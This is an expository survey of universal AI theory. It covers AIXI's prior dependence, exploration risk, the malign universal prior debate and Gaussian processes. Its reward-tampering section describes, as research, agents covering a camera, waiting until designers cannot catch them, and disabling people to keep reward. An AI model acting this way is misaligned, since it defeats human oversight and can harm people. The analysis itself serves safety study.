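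The machine that defines such a prior can be close to an ordinary one. When $\varepsilon=0.01$, it needs only a 7-bit interpreter to run the ordinary machine's programs. In prediction, switching to a machine this close adds at most 7 bits to the total loss, however long the run, but in AIXI the switch can fix the agent's behaviour for as long as the rewards stay high enough.

Leike and Hutter's other construction works for an agent that has two actions and lives for $m$ steps. Their machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask and flips the agent's actions wherever the mask has a 1. All masks are equally likely, so the agent's choices don't affect what it expects to see, and every policy is optimal. This machine is more contrived, because its interpreter is $m$ bits long and the construction fails if the agent lives for more than $m$ steps.

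Bayesian agents avoid these failures under some conditions. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than guessing. But if AIXI counts only the next reward, it predicts well, because the prospect of zero reward later doesn't affect its choices. Bayesian agents also learn to act optimally in ergodic environments, where the agent can see the state and get from any state to any other, if their planning horizon grows without limit.

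### What is left of AIXI's optimality

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy dominates it by doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that does nothing. Any two different policies A and B act differently after some shared history. Some computable environment gives reward 1 forever after A's action at that point and reward 0 forever after B's. B does worse than A in that environment, so it does not dominate A.

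The intelligence measure depends just as heavily on the prior. For a given version of AIXI, we can define an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent starts with the same action as AIXI, and 1 forever if it starts with any other. Under a universal prior that assigns this environment probability 0.999, that version of AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. Other universal priors bring the score of "do nothing" as close as we like to the highest possible score.

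Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though they allow that it may serve as a gold standard. They would rule out the machines they constructed as unnatural, but that requires a definition of "natural". In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily universal machines simulate one another, by looking for a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists.

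These results are all existence proofs. They show that universality alone cannot guarantee good behaviour, but not that a prior based on an ordinary programming language would be dogmatic. Genewein and colleagues separately question the measure, because average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters for building systems that are useful in ours.

### The price of trying everything

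A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its value eventually approaches the best value attainable from its current position. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this only on average over time. AIXI has neither property, but some agents designed to explore more do. BayesExp explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough, which makes it weakly asymptotically optimal. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn, and is strongly asymptotically optimal under ordinary discounting.

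The phrase "from its current position" greatly weakens this standard. An agent stuck at the bottom of a mineshaft counts as optimal, because nothing it could do there would earn more. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually fall into the mineshaft unless it becomes unable to do so.

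The proof assumes that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward for ever. Suppose an agent tries a course of action only twelve times, although it keeps getting chances to try it again. Some computable environment is identical to the real one except that the thirteenth attempt brings maximal reward from then on. The agent's data fit both environments, and in the second it keeps passing up this reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every computable course of action infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one of these courses of action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%.

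The agent avoids destruction only if opportunities for it stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because anyone who can act freely in the real world has ways to destroy themselves. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents with the weak property, in which the opportunities may continue but not at a steady rate.

AIXI can avoid this because it can stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one lever always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The prior probability is 1/4 that it gives 1 from the start and 1/2 that it never does. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second lever once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, which is more than 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never give 1 rises to 102/103, and another attempt has an expected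 value of at most 0.455. The agent then stops trying the second lever, although there is still a 1 in 103 chance that it would eventually give 1.

So an agent cannot have both this kind of caution and a guarantee of eventual optimality in every computable environment. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the conflict by assuming ergodic environments, in which the agent can undo every mistake. Cohen and colleagues warn that algorithms built on this assumption may fail catastrophically where it is false. Designers can instead rule out some environments in advance, which requires knowing something about the world, or have a trusted mentor do the exploring.

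### Why a reward maximiser would interfere with its reward

In a physical system the reward arrives through a sensor, a wire or a person at a keyboard, and an agent may be able to affect any of these. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. They argued that a reward maximiser would use the box, because the reward is one of those inputs, but that an agent that seeks knowledge would not, because it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself.

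*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a capable agent would look for a way to control its own reward even if nobody supplied one. Suppose a ceiling camera judges how clean a robot's floor is and sends the reward. The rewards so far fit both the hypothesis that reward depends on the floor and the hypothesis that it depends on what the camera reports. The two hypotheses predict different rewards if the robot tapes a photograph of a clean floor over the lens.

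In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen lists six assumptions behind the paper's conclusion. One is that the agent will think of the camera hypothesis. AIXI has it from the start, along with every other computable hypothesis. A more limited learner might never form it, but a system able to outwit people would presumably understand cameras at least as well as they do.

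The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, counting what it would learn from an experiment as part of the experiment's value. AIXI does this by definition. Trained networks may not, and they may not pursue reward at all, an objection raised in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Only evidence from real systems can settle whether trained networks do either.

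The argument also assumes that the agent has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended. The designers might try to teach the robot that hypothesis by giving it zero reward whenever something covers the lens. But that penalty also reaches the robot as a number, so the data still fit the hypothesis that the number itself is what counts. As Cohen and colleagues put it, the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". As with the dogmatic prior, the data don't change the relative probability of the two hypotheses. A prior that favoured the intended hypothesis strongly enough would therefore restrain the robot, but the designers would need to know how to build such a prior.

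Another premise is that the robot loses little reward by testing the hypotheses. Suppose that honest cleaning gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Covering the lens gives 1 per step for ever if the camera hypothesis is right, and otherwise loses the robot one step's reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the test is worthwhile once the robot gives the camera hypothesis a probability of about 1%. A robot that counts only the next reward would need more than 50%, which is why Cohen and colleagues discuss short planning horizons as one remedy. The robot stands to lose much more if the designers switch off any robot they catch trying the test. But a robot that foresees this has a reason to wait until they can't catch it, so the threat works only as far as the designers can monitor the robot.

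The remaining premises are that some way of securing the reward exists and that the agent can carry it out against people who object. Neither holds for a robot that can only drive around a flat, but a system that writes and runs code on the internet has far more options. People may also have help from capable AI systems, so an agent that could beat unaided humans might still fail.

Taping over a lens harms nobody, but an agent whose reward is already at the maximum can still raise the probability of keeping it there, say from 0.999 to 0.9999, by disabling anyone who might remove the tape. An expected-reward maximiser will reduce any remaining risk, however small, if doing so increases its expected reward. The researchers concluded in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. Cohen argues in his essay that the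 probability of such a catastrophe is above 35%.

AIXI satisfies the premises about hypotheses and planning by definition, but whether it satisfies the one about bias depends on its prior. Given Leike and Hutter's results, nobody can say what AIXI would do without specifying the universal Turing machine that defines that prior. The argument makes interference likely for a capable long-term planner whose prior does not happen to favour what its designers meant, but it does not prove that every AIXI would interfere.

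Some designs change what the agent maximises. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes an agent that judges possible futures by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by rewriting that function. If the function relies on a camera, the agent could still gain by covering the lens, and preventing that takes a separate safeguard. An agent might instead learn its reward function as it goes. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* proves that if this learning consists purely of discovering facts about the environment, the agent can't rig the process in favour of a function that is easier to satisfy.

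### Which goals a reward can express

The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising expected total reward. Michael Bowling and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), worked out which preferences satisfy it. Four of their conditions are the classical axioms of expected utility:

- One can compare any two options.
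- The comparisons never run in a circle.
- Mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order.
- No outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.

The fifth condition, which concerns time, ensures that the worth of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted worth of the rest.

Some ordinary goals fail these conditions. Suppose a courier firm wants the fastest route with a crash risk below 1%. It prefers a fast route with a risk of 0.9% to a slow one with no risk. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the van takes the chosen route or a detour with a risk of 1.5%. The overall risk is then 1.2% with the fast route, which breaks the limit, and 0.75% with the slow one. The firm now prefers the slow route, so no combination of a reward for speed and a penalty for crashes can express its rule.

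"Deliver exactly one parcel" is less of a problem. The reward for a delivery must depend on whether the agent has already made one, which is easy if the agent's state records past deliveries. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that results on the reward hypothesis typically assume that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. AIXI doesn't need this assumption, because its environments can compute a reward from the whole history.

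Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI by replacing the reward signal with a utility for each entire history of actions and percepts. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility is continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future can change it only slightly. Otherwise there may be no optimal policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ is worth $1-1/t$. Waiting one more step always raises the payoff, but an agent that never presses the button gets nothing.

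The extended agent also has to put a value on histories that break off, because AIXI's mixture, like Solomonoff's, includes programs that may stop producing output. The usual interpretation is that the agent dies at that point and earns nothing afterwards. If all rewards are negative, death is then the best outcome, and Martin, Everitt and Hutter have described the suicidal behaviour that results. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the end of a program's output tends to coincide with the agent's death. They propose treating the missing output as ignorance about what comes next and assuming the worst possible continuation.

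This choice can change what the agent does. In one example, a safe action always pays 1, while a risky one has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction each time and otherwise pays 2. The rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If an ending means death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation, which still pays 1 per step because this environment has no lower reward, and always taking the risk is worth 4/3. When zero is a possible reward and none is negative, the two interpretations give the same values.

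A utility over percepts does not stop an agent from covering the lens with a photograph, because the photograph changes the percepts. The utility would have to depend on the floor itself. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies rewards that depend on things the agent cannot perceive. An agent can maximise the expected value of such a reward given its evidence, but its regret is harder to analyse, because regret compares it with an agent that knows the true environment and therefore the true rewards. For a universal mixture, the designer would also have to specify which part of each program represents the floor.

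### An agent outside its own world

AIXI is uncomputable, but its hypotheses are limited to what programs can generate, so none of them contains AIXI. Genewein and colleagues note that it can't consider itself or other AIXI agents as part of its environment. It could learn that zero reward follows a blow to its casing, but it has no hypothesis in which the blow changes how it reasons.

Other agents create a related difficulty. A Bayesian learner is guaranteed to learn to predict another agent only if its prior assigns positive probability to that agent's behaviour, a condition called a grain of truth. Two AIXIs playing against each other do not generally meet this condition. Enlarging the class of hypotheses to include AIXI may not solve the problem, because an agent that reasons over the larger class is more complex and may fall outside that class.

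In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) replace environments with "universes" that contain the agent, which predicts its own actions along with its percepts. They obtain a grain of truth from a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Either definite answer would be false. The oracle instead answers at random with equal probabilities, so the program is equally likely to output 1 or 0. This avoids the contradiction that Putnam's construction creates for computable predictors.

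If these agents' priors contain a grain of truth, their predictions converge, and agents that model one another make consistent predictions. They also act differently from AIXI. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent defects if it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own, because defecting gives a higher reward whatever the copy does. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's. If it believes with probability $p$ that the copy will match its choice, it expects $3p$ from cooperating and $5-4p$ from defecting, so it cooperates when $p$ is above 5/7.

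Meulemans and colleagues argue that a universal prior supports such beliefs, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence in this way, and under causal decision theory, the agent should defect even against an exact copy of itself.

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* objects that agents using reflective oracles must all make the same arbitrary choice from an enormous range of consistent oracles. Nothing guarantees this when different people build the agents separately. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe also converge only to a "subjective" equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally given its own beliefs. Its beliefs about actions it never takes may be false, as with the dogmatic prior. The theory shows that agents can reason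 consistently about worlds that contain them, but it doesn't provide a program that does so.

### Optimality without a model of the world

AIXI plans by simulating environments. Much of practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning it learns which actions lead to reward without representing how the world works. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves that a model-free agent called AIQI is optimal in general environments. Whether any model-free agent could be was previously an open problem.

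AIQI applies Bayes' rule to hypotheses about its future reward. For each action, it predicts the total discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. With a small probability $\tau$, it acts at random. The true total for an action is not available until $H$ steps later, so AIQI adds completed totals to its data at regular intervals.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's value eventually comes within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable from its current position. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their theorem requires a random action at most once in 1,000 steps, a horizon of 66 steps and totals rounded to at least 1,000 levels. Lattimore and Hutter had already proved that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can achieve this for every margin below 1/4. Kim and Lee also use their method to repair a proof for Self-AIXI,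 an agent that predicts its own behaviour instead of planning. The original proof relied on unjustified assumptions, which they remove by adding random exploration.

The theorem about AIQI assumes a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's hypotheses must include the true distribution of its future rewards. That distribution depends on AIQI's own behaviour, and the known way to satisfy the assumption again uses a reflective oracle. AIQI is also worse than AIXI at learning from another policy's behaviour. If some policy can become optimal using data that another policy generated, AIXI can too. But AIQI may learn which actions led to high rewards under the other policy, and these may not be the best actions under its own.

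AIQI still faces the exploration dilemma, despite its guarantee. If it has ten actions and one is always fatal, random exploration at a rate of 1 in 1,000 will choose the fatal action about once in 10,000 steps. AIQI also still has an incentive to interfere with its reward, even though it lacks a world model. It can't simulate what would happen if it covered the camera, but if a random action did so and the reward rose, it would come to predict more reward from doing it again.

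## The argument that a universal prior can be manipulated

A universal prior gives weight to every program, including programs that compute worlds with intelligent beings. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that such beings could steer the predictions of anyone who used the prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) expands the argument and collects objections to it. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025. The argument is an informal thought experiment, and much of the debate concerns quantities that nobody can measure.

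### The argument step by step

Suppose a laboratory feeds a universal predictor years of records from its computers. It then asks which of several programs it would be glad to have run. The argument has five premises:

1. Some very short programs compute whole universes in which intelligent life evolves.
2. Some of the beings in those universes want to influence people elsewhere who make decisions with a universal prior.
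3. These beings can work out what data such a user has seen and write the same data somewhere in their own universe. A program that computes their universe and reads that spot then predicts the user's data correctly.
4. When the user faces an important decision, the beings can write a continuation that serves their own aims.
5. Together, such programs have a weight close to or above that of the honest explanation of the data.

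If all five hold, the beings control much of the forecast when the laboratory relies on it. Xu chose the question of which program to run next as an example because the beings could answer with a program that brings them into existence.

The case for the first premise is that a universal prior counts a program's length and ignores its running time. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours, and it produces rich patterns. Xu guesses that its rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and an instruction for reading one cell would take about 16 bytes (128 bits). He gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with intelligent life.

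The shortest explanation of our data could involve simulating a different universe. Xu compares this to an awkward version of the programming language Python in which every letter outside quotation marks must appear ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and call the command that runs quoted text. Similarly, a program that predicts what a person will type could simulate the person, the Earth or the whole universe. Describing the whole universe may take fewer bits than describing the Earth, because its starting conditions are simpler. Describing a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours might take fewer still.

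A predictor that is right for years and then wrong would normally need extra instructions to make the switch, like the program that prints nines and then a phone number. Here the program doesn't need them, because it computes a universe and the switch follows from what the inhabitants decide.

Civilisations with different aims might cancel out one another's influence. Xu replies that the simplest interested civilisation could outweigh the rest, since weight falls exponentially with program length. If 100 civilisations had equal weight, each could act with a probability of 1% and would then get a hundredth of the influence on average.

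### Counting the bits

The fifth premise depends on the difference between two program lengths. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes an accounting by Wei Dai, another participant in the debate:

$$L_{\text{honest}}=K(P)+K(I\mid P)+K(\text{pointer to the observer})$$

$$L_{\text{sim}}=K(P')+K(I'\mid P')+K(\text{pointer to the simulated observer})$$

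$P$ and $I$ are our universe's laws of physics and starting conditions, and $P'$ and $I'$ are those of the simulators' universe. The pointer specifies where in the universe to read the data. The simulators' technology adds nothing to the length, because it arises from running their laws forward.

Dai simplifies the comparison by assuming that both universes have the same laws. The example below makes the same assumption and splits the simulators' pointer into three parts. All the numbers are invented.

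| Part of the description | Honest explanation | Simulators | Can anyone estimate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 400 bits | 400 bits | No, but they cancel if the laws are the same |
| Starting conditions | 100 | 100 | No |
| Where to read the data | 300 | 250 | No, for either universe |
| Share of civilisations that try this | 0 | 20 | No |
| Which user's data they write | 0 | 20 | No |
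| Total | 800 | 790 | |

The simulators' program is 10 bits shorter, so it has 1,024 times the weight of the honest one and 99.9% of their combined weight. If the simulators needed 270 bits instead of 250 to specify where to read the data, the honest program would have 99.9% of the weight. An error of 20 bits in any one of these terms reverses the result.

Defenders of the argument expect a shorter pointer on the simulators' side because the simulators can choose a spot that a short program would find. In the Game of Life, for example, they might choose cells near those that were switched on at the start. A camera in our world sits wherever someone put it, and nothing in the laws of physics marks out that spot.

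They can also concentrate on users whose universal machine gives the simulators' own universe a short description. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a machine, which saves the simulators 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in 1,000 is important enough to manipulate, they save about 10 more bits. Christiano calls this advantage the anthropic update. No data support these guesses, and an honest program could in principle make the same update.

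Dai imagines simulators who run a trillion copies of the user's world. According to a reply under Wyeth's essay, this does not multiply the simulators' weight by a trillion, because a program has to specify which copy to read, and picking one out of a trillion takes about 40 bits. The trillion copies together therefore weigh about as much as a single copy that needed no such choice.

### Could the beings know what to write?

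Michael Cohen disputes the third premise in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. A program writes its output to a tape that nothing inside the computed universe can read, so the beings there can't observe which part of their universe the program outputs. For every program that writes a 1 in some circumstance, an equally short one writes a 0 instead. Cohen concludes that the beings have almost no way to control the output deliberately.

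Christiano answers that they don't need to know. They can write the data in many ways at once, for example in high-energy photons or clumps of matter the size of stars. Programs that read one of these messages correctly keep their weight, and the others lose theirs because they mispredict. Swapping 0 and 1 halves the weight of the honest explanation too. The attempt can also take few resources on average, because a civilisation that makes it with a probability of only 1% loses about 7 bits.

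Cohen then estimated how many bits each step requires: 18 for the beings to emerge, 18 for the output not to begin before then, 40 for a correct guess about the output, 15 for the decision to reproduce users' data and 5 for the decision to deviate later, for a total of 96. He estimated 30 bits for a rival program that selects data important to decision-makers without any beings doing the selecting. On these estimates, the rival has $2^{66}$ times the weight of the manipulators.

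The estimates are much too loose to settle the matter. Cohen's ranges cover only where he expected his estimates to land after an hour's thought. Even so, his range for the rival is 18 to 100 bits, and the low ends for the manipulators' steps add up to 47. When Christiano pressed him on the guess about the output, Cohen cut it from 40 bits to 25. He also accepted that a program could save more bits by searching for messages that civilisations seem to have left on purpose. Christiano found it surprising, but "not totally indefensible", that only about one civilisation in a million would try, as the last two steps imply.

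The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). Beings inside a program can influence the true universal prior, but they can't simulate anyone who uses it, because they can compute only what programs can compute. They can simulate users of practical approximations, but these favour programs that give answers quickly, so a program that has to compute whole galaxies before it predicts anything would get little weight.

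One reply compares the beings to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how officials decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. On this view, rough knowledge of the prior is enough, and it is reasonable to assume a very capable civilisation would acquire it. nostalgebraist answers that small departures from an ideal can change the outcome completely. For example, a theory of airflow that leaves out the thin layer of slow air next to a wing gets the large-scale forces wrong. Nobody in the exchange shows whether rough knowledge of the prior is enough, so the third premise remains an assumption.

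### Why good predictions are not a defence

The bound on a universal predictor's total error doesn't rule out manipulation, because it doesn't fix when the errors occur. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the bound allows 100 forecasts that each give the true outcome a probability of only 1/1,024. Manipulators could predict accurately for years, then make wrong predictions when important decisions depend on them.

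A deterministic program loses all its weight if it outputs one wrong bit. But a single error may be enough to manipulate an irreversible decision, and a false forecast about an option that nobody takes is never tested, so the program that made it loses no weight. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that a good program would fail, the laboratory never runs it and never discovers the mistake. AIXI's dogmatic prior survives in the same way.

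Wyeth argues that the threat should fade over time, because simulators would intervene at moments with short descriptions, and these become rarer as the record grows. Each one that passes without interference counts against the programs that would have interfered. However, complexity grows so slowly that a predictor might still expect interference for many years, especially around important events. Dai adds that simulators could stop each simulation after intervening and start new ones from an untouched copy, which would keep up their combined weight.

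A commenter under Wyeth's essay proposes a computable version that gives equal weight to all programs up to a fixed length and discards any that exceed a time limit. As with the ideal version, its errors exceed those of any predictor within both limits by an amount that depends on that predictor's complexity, and the same objection about timing applies. Another commenter points out that the time limit would probably exclude a faithful simulation of our universe, because that takes an enormous amount of computing. The search might then settle on some faster method of induction that has a prior, and perhaps goals, of its own. The first commenter would accept any computable predictor that works well, and notes that most of science also relies on approximations.

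The speed prior penalises each program by the logarithm of its running time instead of setting a fixed limit. Xu thinks this could reduce the weight of simulated civilisations, which need a long time to evolve before they predict anything, but a universe with very fast inhabitants might still dominate the prior. He also suggests choosing the universal machine according to precise historical data that would take a lot of computation to simulate. Simulators who couldn't predict the choice would lose the advantage of selecting their targets. This fails if some of them can simulate the history with little computation, or if they coordinate across universes.

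### Should the user simply believe the prior?

Wyeth used to reject the argument on the ground that reasoning with the universal prior is correct. On this view, if the prior gives a high probability to our being in a simulation whose owners will interfere, we should also think that likely, and the prediction is not the result of an attack.

He partly changed his mind after discussions at a conference in 2025. Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that a computer inside the world is making the predictions. Under its prior, the data could have come from inside a star or from a random cloud of dust. An explanation without simulators therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a decision-maker. An explanation with simulators who care only about decision-makers already includes most of that information. But the user already knows that any predictor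 must run somewhere in the world, so the user has no reason to favor the simulator explanation for accounting for that fact.

Wyeth can't tell whether this saving makes up for the extra length of describing the simulators' physics, and says only that the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed". He still guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice, because the simulators' success depends on so many conditions. Their universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may be long. Its inhabitants must have a lot of computing power and care strongly about universes they will never visit. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators. The user's universe must be computable, and the predictor must be able to reason about the simulators.

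Other critics argue from decision theory that an agent could adopt a policy of never doing what simulators want, which would leave them no reason to simulate it. The usual answer is that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and the manipulation affects those beliefs. One critic replies that the agent's policy affects how likely the simulation is, but this reply depends on a way of reasoning about alternative policies that nobody has made precise.

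The simulators' motives also depend on decision theory. Christiano notes that a user who reasons about the universal prior doesn't run the simulators' universe, so the simulators' choices don't cause the user's forecast in the ordinary sense. If no civilisation regards this kind of influence as a reason to act, the second premise is false. He considers the argument most robust when the user simulates the early history of some civilisations to see what they commit to, because a commitment then has an ordinary causal effect.

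### An argument without Solomonoff induction

David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the argument doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. In his example, humanity asks an honest, superintelligent oracle whether its president, ten years later, will approve of having gone to war with aliens or of having surrendered to them. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice. But the oracle reasons that such pivotal moments are rare in reality and easy to simulate, so it is probably in a simulation. It also estimates that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' and would reward surrender by simulating a president who approves of it. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of surrender, and humanity surrenders.

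Here the oracle relies only on a count of simulated and real oracles, without a universal prior. The Solomonoff version depends on how short a description can locate a simulation, instead of how many simulations there are. Matolcsi regards the arguments as otherwise the same.

Matolcsi attributes the mistake partly to a difference in evidence. A farmer whose planet the oracle has given away can object that nobody would simulate a farmer's life in detail just to fool an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. But Matolcsi mostly blames the practice of asking for probabilities when the stakes differ. Suppose the oracle gives a 99% probability to a simulation in which surrender gains one unit of value, and 1% to a real world in which it loses a million. Surrender would then probably turn out well, but its expected value is about −9,999. He recommends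 betting largely as if one were in the real world. This protects a user who can compare the stakes, but it does not correct the oracle's forecasts.

### What would follow for learners that can run

Xu acknowledges that the argument may have no practical relevance because the Solomonoff prior is so hard to compute, and Matolcsi doubts that it matters in the near future. But Christiano applies roughly the same reasoning to neural networks in *Better priors as a safety problem*. He argues that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes the network generalise in ways its designers would not endorse, and he considers this an alignment problem.

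In a review of Xu's essay, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy goes further, arguing that the attack needs only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses stated directly in terms of the learner's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out which civilisations would run simulations. She expects the problem to extend to speed priors and neural networks, since any powerful agent needs to prefer simple explanations. Withholding the reasoning power would be a fragile defence, because it would fail as systems improved. She thinks a robust defence probably requires hypotheses that describe a world containing the learner, and AIXI has no such hypotheses.

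A reply to nostalgebraist describes a version of the danger that involves no other universes. If a learning algorithm made the best possible use of its computing power, no agent hidden among its hypotheses could gain weight by predicting better than the alternatives. Real algorithms fall short of this, so they may find a more efficient reasoner while searching and come to rely on it, even if its goals differ from those of their designers.

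## What is proved about kernel methods and Gaussian processes

In kernel methods and Gaussian processes, the designer chooses one measure of similarity, the kernel. A short program can then evaluate a formula that gives predictions and error ranges. By contrast, a universal prior covers every computable hypothesis, but no computer can evaluate it exactly.

### Two derivations of one prediction

Suppose there are $n$ inputs $x_i$ with readings $y_i$, and each reading is the value of an unknown function plus some noise. Kernel ridge regression chooses the function that minimises

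$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\,\|f\|^2$$

The first term penalises a poor fit. In the second, $\|f\|$ is the norm of the function. The kernel defines this norm, which grows as the function gets rougher. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily roughness counts.

The search covers infinitely many functions, but the best one is always a weighted sum of kernels, one centred on each data point. To prove this, split any candidate into a sum of that form and a remainder at right angles to all such sums. The remainder is zero at every data point, so it can't improve the fit, but it adds to the norm. The best function therefore has no remainder. That leaves $n$ weights to find, and setting the derivative to zero gives

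$$\hat f(x)=\mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

Here $K$ is the $n\times n$ table of similarities between data points, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the similarity of $x$ to each data point, $\mathbf{y}$ lists the readings, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

A Gaussian process starts from probability. Before any data arrive, the function's values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution, with mean zero and with covariances that the kernel supplies. Each reading adds independent normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The value at $x$ and the readings are then jointly normal too, and the standard rule for conditioning one normal variable on others gives the posterior mean and variance:

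$$m(x)=\mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

$$v(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

Given the same kernel and $n$ data points, kernel ridge regression with regularization constant $\lambda$ and Gaussian process regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$ make the same predictions when $n\lambda=\sigma^2$. Kanagawa and colleagues explain this geometrically, as both methods project the unknown value onto the space that the data span.

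With a single reading, the mean and variance can be calculated by hand. If the kernel is $k(x,x')=e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, the reading is $y=1$ at $x=0$ and the noise variance is 0.1, then $K$ is the number 1, and inverting the matrix $K+0.1I$ means dividing by 1.1. The mean at $x$ is $k(x,0)/1.1$ and the variance is $1-k(x,0)^2/1.1$.

| $x$ | Similarity to the data point | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
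| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Kernel ridge regression with $\lambda=0.1$ chooses the weight $\alpha$ that minimises $(\alpha-1)^2+0.1\alpha^2$. This weight is $1/1.1$, which gives the same means as the Gaussian process. At $x=3$ the reading has almost no influence, so the Gaussian process's prediction is close to the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1.

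### Why people call these learners analysable

A learner is analysable to the extent that someone can work out its behaviour before running it. With a fixed kernel, the same data always give the same answer, which doesn't depend on a random starting point or on when training stopped.

Each prediction is a weighted sum of past readings, so a user can trace it to particular cases. Suppose a second reading of 0.8 arrives at $x=0.5$. The prediction at $x=1$ is then $1.01\times0.8-0.26\times1\approx0.55$. The first reading gets a negative weight because the two readings are close together, and a fall from 1 to 0.8 suggests a further fall. If the second reading turns out to be 0.1 too high, correcting it lowers the prediction by 0.101.

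The variance formula doesn't contain the readings, so an engineer can calculate how much a planned measurement will narrow the range before taking it. The drawback is that a wildly unexpected reading doesn't widen the range. If the first reading had been 100 instead of 1, the variance at $x=1$ would still be 0.67, although a reading of 100 would be overwhelming evidence that the prior was wrong.

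The formulas also allow proofs about whole regions of inputs. In *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018) derive an upper limit on the probability that, somewhere in the region around a test point, the function differs from its value at that point by more than a chosen amount. Such a limit can show, with a stated probability, that no small change to an input will cause a large error.

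Some kernels can be read as a description of the data. Wilson and Adams (2013), in *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, introduced the spectral mixture kernel, which for inputs a distance $\tau$ apart is

$$k(\tau)=\sum_{q} w_q\, e^{-2\pi^2\tau^2 v_q}\cos(2\pi\tau\mu_q)$$

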